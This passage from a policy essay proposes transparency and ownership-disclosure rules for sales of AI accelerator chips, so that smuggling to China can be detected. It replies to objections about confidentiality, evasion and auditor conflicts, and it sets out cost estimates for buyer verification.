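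The Iran rule is a useful precedent because it drops the materiality test, the test that lets Nvidia leave a $23 million cluster out of its reports. A company that makes a disclosure under the rule must also notify the SEC separately. The SEC passes the notice to the president and Congress, and the president must begin a sanctions investigation.

A rule for chips would differ in that it would mostly cover lawful sales. Each quarter, a seller might publish the number of controlled accelerators it delivered to each country, broken down by the home country of the buyer's ultimate owner. Nvidia's report would then separate AI chips from gaming cards and identify purchases by Chinese companies in Malaysia as Chinese.

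Relying on securities law alone would leave a large gap. Aivres is private, so those rules would not cover it, and Nvidia's report might show only that its chips went to an American server maker. It would be better to use export-control law to require whoever exports the finished server to report, and have BIS publish the totals. Exporters already declare the destination of each shipment, so the main addition would be the ultimate owner.

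The rule would need a definition of ownership. BIS has proposed one for American cloud companies, which would have to identify foreign customers and their beneficial owners. According to National Law Review, the proposal defines a beneficial owner as anyone who holds at least 25% of a customer or exercises "substantial control" over it. The control test is important for cases like Megaspeed.

### Objections and replies

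Companies would object that the figures reveal their customers and plans, which is a fair concern in countries with only one or two large buyers. BIS could combine the figures for small countries and delay publication by several months, as statistical agencies often do with sensitive data. Nvidia and AMD have also published sales of particular chips to China when investors needed to know, without obvious harm to either company.

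Disclosure can also warn evaders. Beijing Asiacom stopped naming its suppliers after 2022, and anyone who knows that analysts search for "H100" can write "adapter" instead. Publishing country totals would reveal little, but BIS should keep serial numbers, inspection plans and search details confidential. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a method can be worthwhile even if smugglers can evade it, because evasion takes money and time. Evasion takes more of both when BIS uses several methods together.

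The proposals would give private companies more of the government's work, and sellers have a financial reason not to find problems. However, BIS can't examine every transaction itself. The Senate report notes that Russia imported $8.8 billion of high-priority goods in more than 800,000 transactions in ten months of 2023. Independent auditors could help if BIS accredits them and checks their work, since an auditor who depends on an exporter for fees also has a conflict of interest. BIS would also need to protect companies that made honest, careful checks. Otherwise, companies might refuse customers with complicated ownership.

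The cost varies widely by method. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that reply-time verification would cost less than $1 million to develop and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Even the highest annual figure is about 0.01% of Nvidia's revenue in a recent quarter. Site visits need far more staff, so BIS would have to save them for high-risk buyers, even if it received the $450 million the administration requested for BIS's 2027 budget.

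Ownership checks would be hardest on small resellers, which can't spread the expense over billions of dollars in sales. The Senate report points out that banks already do similar work to stop money laundering. Relative to the sale price, checking buyers costs less for AI servers than for most goods. The Russian imports averaged about $11,000 per transaction, while one eight-chip server can cost $400,000, so a $2,000 investigation of the buyer would add only 0.5% to the server's price.
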